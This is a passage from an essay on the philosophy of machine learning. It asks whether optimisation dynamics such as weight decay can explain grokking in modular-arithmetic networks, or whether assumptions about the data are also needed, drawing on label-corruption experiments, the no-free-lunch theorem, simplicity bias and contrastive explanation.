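Changing the labels while keeping the training procedure fixed separates the role of the target from that of the optimiser more directly. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced a fraction of the training labels in modular addition with random ones. They trained two-layer networks with squared error and AdamW, and tested them on correct labels.

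A network trained without weight decay on half of the table, with 35% of the training labels corrupted, fitted the wrong labels and still reached nearly 100% test accuracy. With weight decay, the network first did the same and then unlearned the wrong labels. Training accuracy fell to about 65% because the network now gave the true answers for the mislabelled examples, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. Weight decay eventually undid the fit to the training data, so the late stage of that run falls outside premise 1.

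When the researchers corrupted most of the labels, or used very little data, the network fitted all the training data but test accuracy stayed at chance. The optimiser and architecture were the same as in the successful runs. With more training data, the network could generalise despite more corrupted labels, presumably because the larger set also contained more correct examples.

A network with chance accuracy may still have learned something about the rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, about 1,280 correct examples remain, or 10% of the table, fewer than in any of Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking runs. The wrong labels that the network had memorised heavily distorted its output. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency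 in each hidden unit's weights, and the filtered network reached near-perfect test accuracy.

The networks had both memorised the data and found the rule, so a network does not have to do only one or the other. The memorised part hid the rule. But Liu and Lu chose their filter because they knew the solution for modular addition is periodic. When they tried to separate the two parts with a method that did not use this knowledge, test accuracy improved much less.

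## Whether an explanation of generalisation can do without assumptions about the data

When Doshi and colleagues corrupted most of the training labels in modular addition, their network fitted every training label, but its test accuracy stayed at chance. In the extreme case, where each label is decided by an independent coin flip, no network or training procedure can be expected to predict unseen labels better than chance.

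### The coin-flip argument

At every moment of training, a network's predictions depend only on the training data, the initial weights and the algorithm, including its random choices. Suppose an independent flip of a fair coin decides which of two labels each unseen input has. Whatever the network predicts for such an input, it is wrong with probability one half. The expected test error therefore stays at one half throughout training, with or without weight decay, and no training dynamics can produce a late fall in it.

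A late fall in test error can still happen by luck. If the slow phase changes 20 predictions, the chance that all 20 are corrections is about one in a million, as is the chance that all 20 are new mistakes. With 97 possible labels, as in the division table, the flat line would be at about 1% accuracy.

The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues assumes nothing about the labels of unseen inputs. If those labels were coin flips, the theorem's assumptions could all still hold. The weights would then go through the same two phases, but the expected error rate would not change. The assumptions therefore cannot imply a fall in the error rate. Proving such a fall requires a further premise that is false, or at least very improbable, for coin-flip labels. This premise need not be statistical. For ridge regression with a target of zero, Xu and colleagues proved eventual generalisation without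 assuming anything about how the examples were sampled.

Expected loss can fall while the error rate stays the same. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the network outputs f, the expected squared error on a coin-flip label is f² + 1. Suppose weight decay slowly shrinks a typical output on unseen inputs from 3 to 0.1. The expected squared error then falls from 10 to about 1.01, although the network still picks the wrong label half the time. Wolpert (1995) found that his equivalence between learning algorithms holds for error rates but not for squared error. Test loss can therefore fall late in training without the network learning anything about the target. But with coin-flip labels the expected squared error can't go below 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs zero.

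### The no-free-lunch theorem

The coin-flip argument is essentially the no-free-lunch theorem of Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied to one network at different times. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a precise statement. Let A be any rule that turns a training set S of n labelled examples into a classifier. The inputs come from a finite or countable set, the labels are 0 or 1, and some inputs remain unseen. For each input x, let p(x) be the probability that its label is 1, and draw each p(x) independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Then, for every distribution of the inputs and every rule A,

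E[probability that A(S) misclassifies a new input outside S] = ½,

where E averages over the values of p(x) and over training sets.

The rule A could be "train this network for 1,000 steps" or "train it for a million steps". Under the theorem, these are two algorithms with the same average error, so the curve of average test error over training is flat.

The theorem concerns errors only on inputs outside the training set, whereas the error rate in learning theory usually covers all inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this often makes little difference. With inputs of 40 random bits and fewer than a million examples, the two expected error rates differ by less than about one in a million. In modular arithmetic the difference would be large. A network that had memorised half of a table of random binary labels would be right on about 75% of the whole table but only 50% of the unseen half.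 Grokking experiments on modular arithmetic usually measure accuracy on the unseen part of the table, as in the theorem.

Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, distinguishes the version of the theorem that gives all targets equal probability from one that needs no probabilities and only adds up a method's results over all possible targets. For example, with two labels, there are four ways to label two unseen inputs. Any classifier gets both inputs right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the fourth. These counts are the same for the network on the plateau and the network after the slow phase.

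### Whether the uniform average matters

An obvious reply is that an average over all possible targets has little to do with real problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform average amounts to assuming that the next label is still a fair coin toss, however many examples one has seen, so it is not a neutral starting point. Learning is impossible under that assumption, which is why all algorithms do equally well. They also argue that Wolpert has to justify his uniform distribution before his critics have to justify another, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over learning problems would mean.

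Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results, not a belief about the world. He puts more weight on a formula that measures how well an algorithm matches the distribution of targets. For the error rate of a single trained network, the formula reduces to

expected error at time t = Σ P(f | S) · err(hₜ, f), summed over all targets f.

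Here hₜ is the network's classifier at time t, err(hₜ, f) is its error rate on unseen inputs if the target is f, and P(f | S) is the probability of f given the training set S. The training dynamics determine hₜ but not P(f | S). The expected error falls late only if the slow phase moves hₜ closer, on average, to the probable targets. A non-uniform distribution might suit the early network as well as the late one, because, as Wolpert points out, non-uniformity does not by itself favour any particular algorithm.

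The objection to the uniform average is convincing against the claim that all algorithms are equally good, but it does not remove the assumption about the data. Rejecting coin-flip targets means assuming that unseen labels are related to the seen ones, or at least follow some pattern, without specifying which. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves accept a weaker theorem that involves no average, which states that every fixed rule from data to classifiers does badly on some problem that another rule does well on. In a textbook version they cite, if the training set contains at most half of the possible inputs, every rule has an expected error of at least a quarter on some problem that another rule solves perfectly.

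### Guarantees relative to a model

Learning theory does prove guarantees that hold for every target, which can seem to contradict Wolpert. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by noting that many algorithms take two inputs: the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate classifiers. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training set. If there are N candidates and the n examples are independent draws from one source, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

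√(ln N / (2n)).

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the most training errors instead ends up close to the worst candidate. So relative to a given model, one algorithm is clearly better than the other.

The guarantee also holds for coin-flip labels, but it is useless in that case because even the best candidate has an error close to one half. It implies a low error only if the model contains a good classifier, which is an assumption about the target. The assumption that the data are drawn independently is statistical. Xu and colleagues make both kinds of assumption in their proof for ridge regression. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, and that looking for this justification soon leads back to the general problem of induction. *Statistical learning theory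 and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that learning theory can justify an algorithm relative to a model but cannot give any model an absolute justification.

For neural networks, it is not obvious what counts as the model. The set of all weight settings is usually too large to give a useful bound. A small network with 12,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^384,000 possible settings. With 12,769 examples, the number of entries in the addition table modulo 113, the bound above is about 3.2, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that gradient descent reaches only a small and particularly simple part of weight space. Much of the bias would then come from the algorithm, so the model could not be cleanly separated from the method.

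Optimisation theory can help to identify that part. For example, Lyu and colleagues' theorem describes both the early kernel solution and the late solution of certain networks. Given a guarantee relative to each set of solutions, one could ask which set contains a good approximation to the target. But such guarantees do not establish which set is better. If the kernel solution approximates the target better, the same reasoning justifies stopping training early.

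### A shared preference for simplicity

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence for an assumption about data in general. They argue that real data and neural networks are both biased towards simplicity, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Random data are almost never simple in this sense, since at most about two in a million random strings have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

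To test whether real labels are random, they used trained networks to compress them. They stored a compressed network and corrections to its predictions instead of the labels. This took much less space than the labels on most of the tabular datasets they tried, and on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random.

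Researchers found that neural networks also prefer simplicity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave simple number sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and even language models with random weights preferred simple sequences. The researchers also rearranged tables of clicks and airline delays into images, and obtained provable guarantees of generalisation on them for networks designed for images.

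Simplicity also allows a guarantee that makes no assumption about the target. If the examples are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier h satisfies

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for h. Suppose two classifiers fit 5,000 binary labels perfectly. With δ = 0.05, one that has a 500-bit program has an error of at most 19%. For one that needs 5,000 bits, the limit is 59%, which is worse than guessing. If the slow phase leads from a long description to a short one while the fit holds, the guaranteed error falls late. This is perhaps the most promising way to explain generalisation mainly through optimisation.

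But this explanation still relies on a fact about the data, namely that a short program fits the training labels. If 5,000 labels were set by coin flips, the chance that some program of up to 500 bits would fit them all is less than 1 in 2^4,499, so the slow phase of training would almost certainly have no short description to find. Wolpert also objects to using such guarantees once the training set is known, because they fix the target and average over training sets. If a short rule happened to fit coin-flip training labels, the unseen labels would still be coin flips. One can reasonably dismiss this case as too improbable to matter, but only by giving simple targets more weight than a uniform distribution does. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue formally for such a weighting, and Wolpert replies that this simply assumes a particular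 distribution of targets.

Goldblum and colleagues similarly concede that random networks can guess accurately "as long as the true sequence distribution also favors low complexity". Their evidence makes this assumption plausible for many real datasets, which is more than the other replies achieve. The evidence is still inductive, because it supports a claim about a new dataset only if that dataset resembles the old ones. All empirical science has this problem, not just theories of grokking, but those theories still have to include the assumption among their premises.

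The arithmetic tasks partly fit this account. Listing the 9,312 answers in the division table as if they were random would take about 61,000 bits, while a program that computes them needs only a few lines. But a short program for the target is not enough for generalisation, because the network of Power and colleagues never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which also has a very short program. Goldblum and colleagues found the preference for simplicity even in networks with random weights, so this preference alone does not explain why a network's first fit generalises poorly and a later one generalises well.

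### Late rather than early, better rather than worse

People who disagree about whether optimisation explains grokking may be trying to explain different things. In the philosophical essay *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the answer should cite a cause that made the difference between the two cases. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but it cannot explain why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not. A lack of food reserves might explain that.

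One way to study why test error fell late rather than early is to compare runs that differ only in weight decay. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay. The data and the target were the same in every run, so they cannot account for the difference, but the speed of norm reduction can. An optimisation-based explanation can completely account for the timing of the fall in test error.

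Optimisation dynamics don't explain every difference in timing. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, generalisation was about seven times as fast with 720 examples as with 400, and the optimiser was the same, so the sample size explains the difference.

One way to explain why test error fell rather than rose is to compare targets that share a training set. In the two-weight example, the same training run improved the prediction for one held-out label and worsened it for another, so only the target made the difference. One can also keep the target and change the penalty. In Junior et al.'s sparse recovery experiment, the absolute-value penalty recovered the true vector and weight decay did not, so the penalty explains why only one model generalised. The data is therefore not the only possible explanation for an improvement.

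Lipton acknowledges that his account does not settle what to do when two cases differ in several ways. Lyu and colleagues' grokking experiments differ from their misgrokking experiments in several ways.

He also points out that a valid derivation can fail to answer the question. A derivation from physical laws may show why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but if it assumes that the glass stayed intact, it cannot explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. Premise 3 of the optimisation-based explanation, that the later solution generalises better, is a similar assumption. The conclusion follows if one grants it, but the explanation does not show why the later solution generalises better.

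### Predicting the improvement beforehand

Explaining the improvement can also mean showing that someone could have predicted it. Suppose an observer watches a network during its plateau and knows the algorithm, the current weights and the training set, but no other labels. The observer can use the two-phase theorem to estimate when predictions on unseen inputs are likely to change. The observer could also simulate the rest of the run to see which predictions will change and how, but would not know which changes are corrections.

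Labelled validation examples would help, because they carry information about the target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee for choosing among m algorithms, and we can apply it to m stopping times. Suppose we train a network on half of n independent examples, save it at each of the m times, and keep the saved version with the fewest errors on the other half. Its expected error exceeds that of the best stopping time by at most √(ln m / n). With 100 saved networks and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 2.1 percentage points. We can use this method to choose between the early and late networks without a theory of why one is better, but we have to train the late network first. During the plateau, validation errors show only that the network generalises poorly so far.

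Predicting the improvement in advance requires knowing something about the target or having experience with similar tasks. In ridge regression, one can calculate Xu and colleagues' bounds before training only if one knows the norm of the true weights and some facts about the inputs. Truong and colleagues' formula for the remaining delay assumes that the network will eventually generalise. A prediction based on past runs can be accurate without explaining why the later solution is better.

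### The best case for a conditional explanation

Defenders of the optimisation account can defend a conditional claim. If the first fitted solution predicts the target poorly, and the small-norm solution reached in the slow phase predicts it well, then the test loss falls after the fit, on a time scale of 1/λ. They do not have to claim that training dynamics produce generalisation whatever the data.

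Many good explanations leave some necessary conditions unstated. Lipton's example is a fire, which needs both a spark and oxygen, although normally only the spark explains it. He adds that deriving a real event from laws and a full list of conditions is usually impractical. Comparing the event with a similar case is easier because it holds the shared conditions fixed without listing them. On this view, the match between the target and small-norm solutions is a background condition, like the oxygen.

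The conditional explanation also has practical advantages. It covers low-rank matrices, sparse coefficients and curves with few kinks with a single mechanism, and it suggests ways to shorten the delay, such as stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights. The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that networks and real targets often match to some degree. A separate theory of the data for each task would not change the mechanism.

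### The best case that it is incomplete

The comparison with oxygen is also the weak point, because oxygen can stay in the background only by being nearly always present, whether or not a fire starts. The agreement between the target and small-norm solutions is much less reliable. With the same network and training procedure, it can disappear when researchers remove examples, choose a different operation or corrupt the labels. By Lipton's standard, a condition that holds in the runs that generalise and fails in those that do not belongs in the explanation of why their outcomes differ.

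The conditional claim can also become circular. Its condition is that the first solution predicts poorly and the later one predicts well, which already includes the improvement, so the dynamics explain only the order in which training reaches the two solutions and when it does so. If the only evidence for the condition is that the test loss fell, the claim does not explain why it fell.

The explanation avoids circularity only if it states the condition without mentioning test loss, for example in terms of the rank of the matrix, the norm of the true weights, or the number of examples relative to the noise features. One can then check the condition separately, and it may turn out to be false. The assumptions behind each stage of the ridge regression proof can be checked this way, as can the existence of the small network that Mohamadi and colleagues built by hand for modular addition. In both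 cases, a theorem about sampled data links a small norm to low test error, and the training dynamics matter because they determine whether and when the network reaches a small norm.
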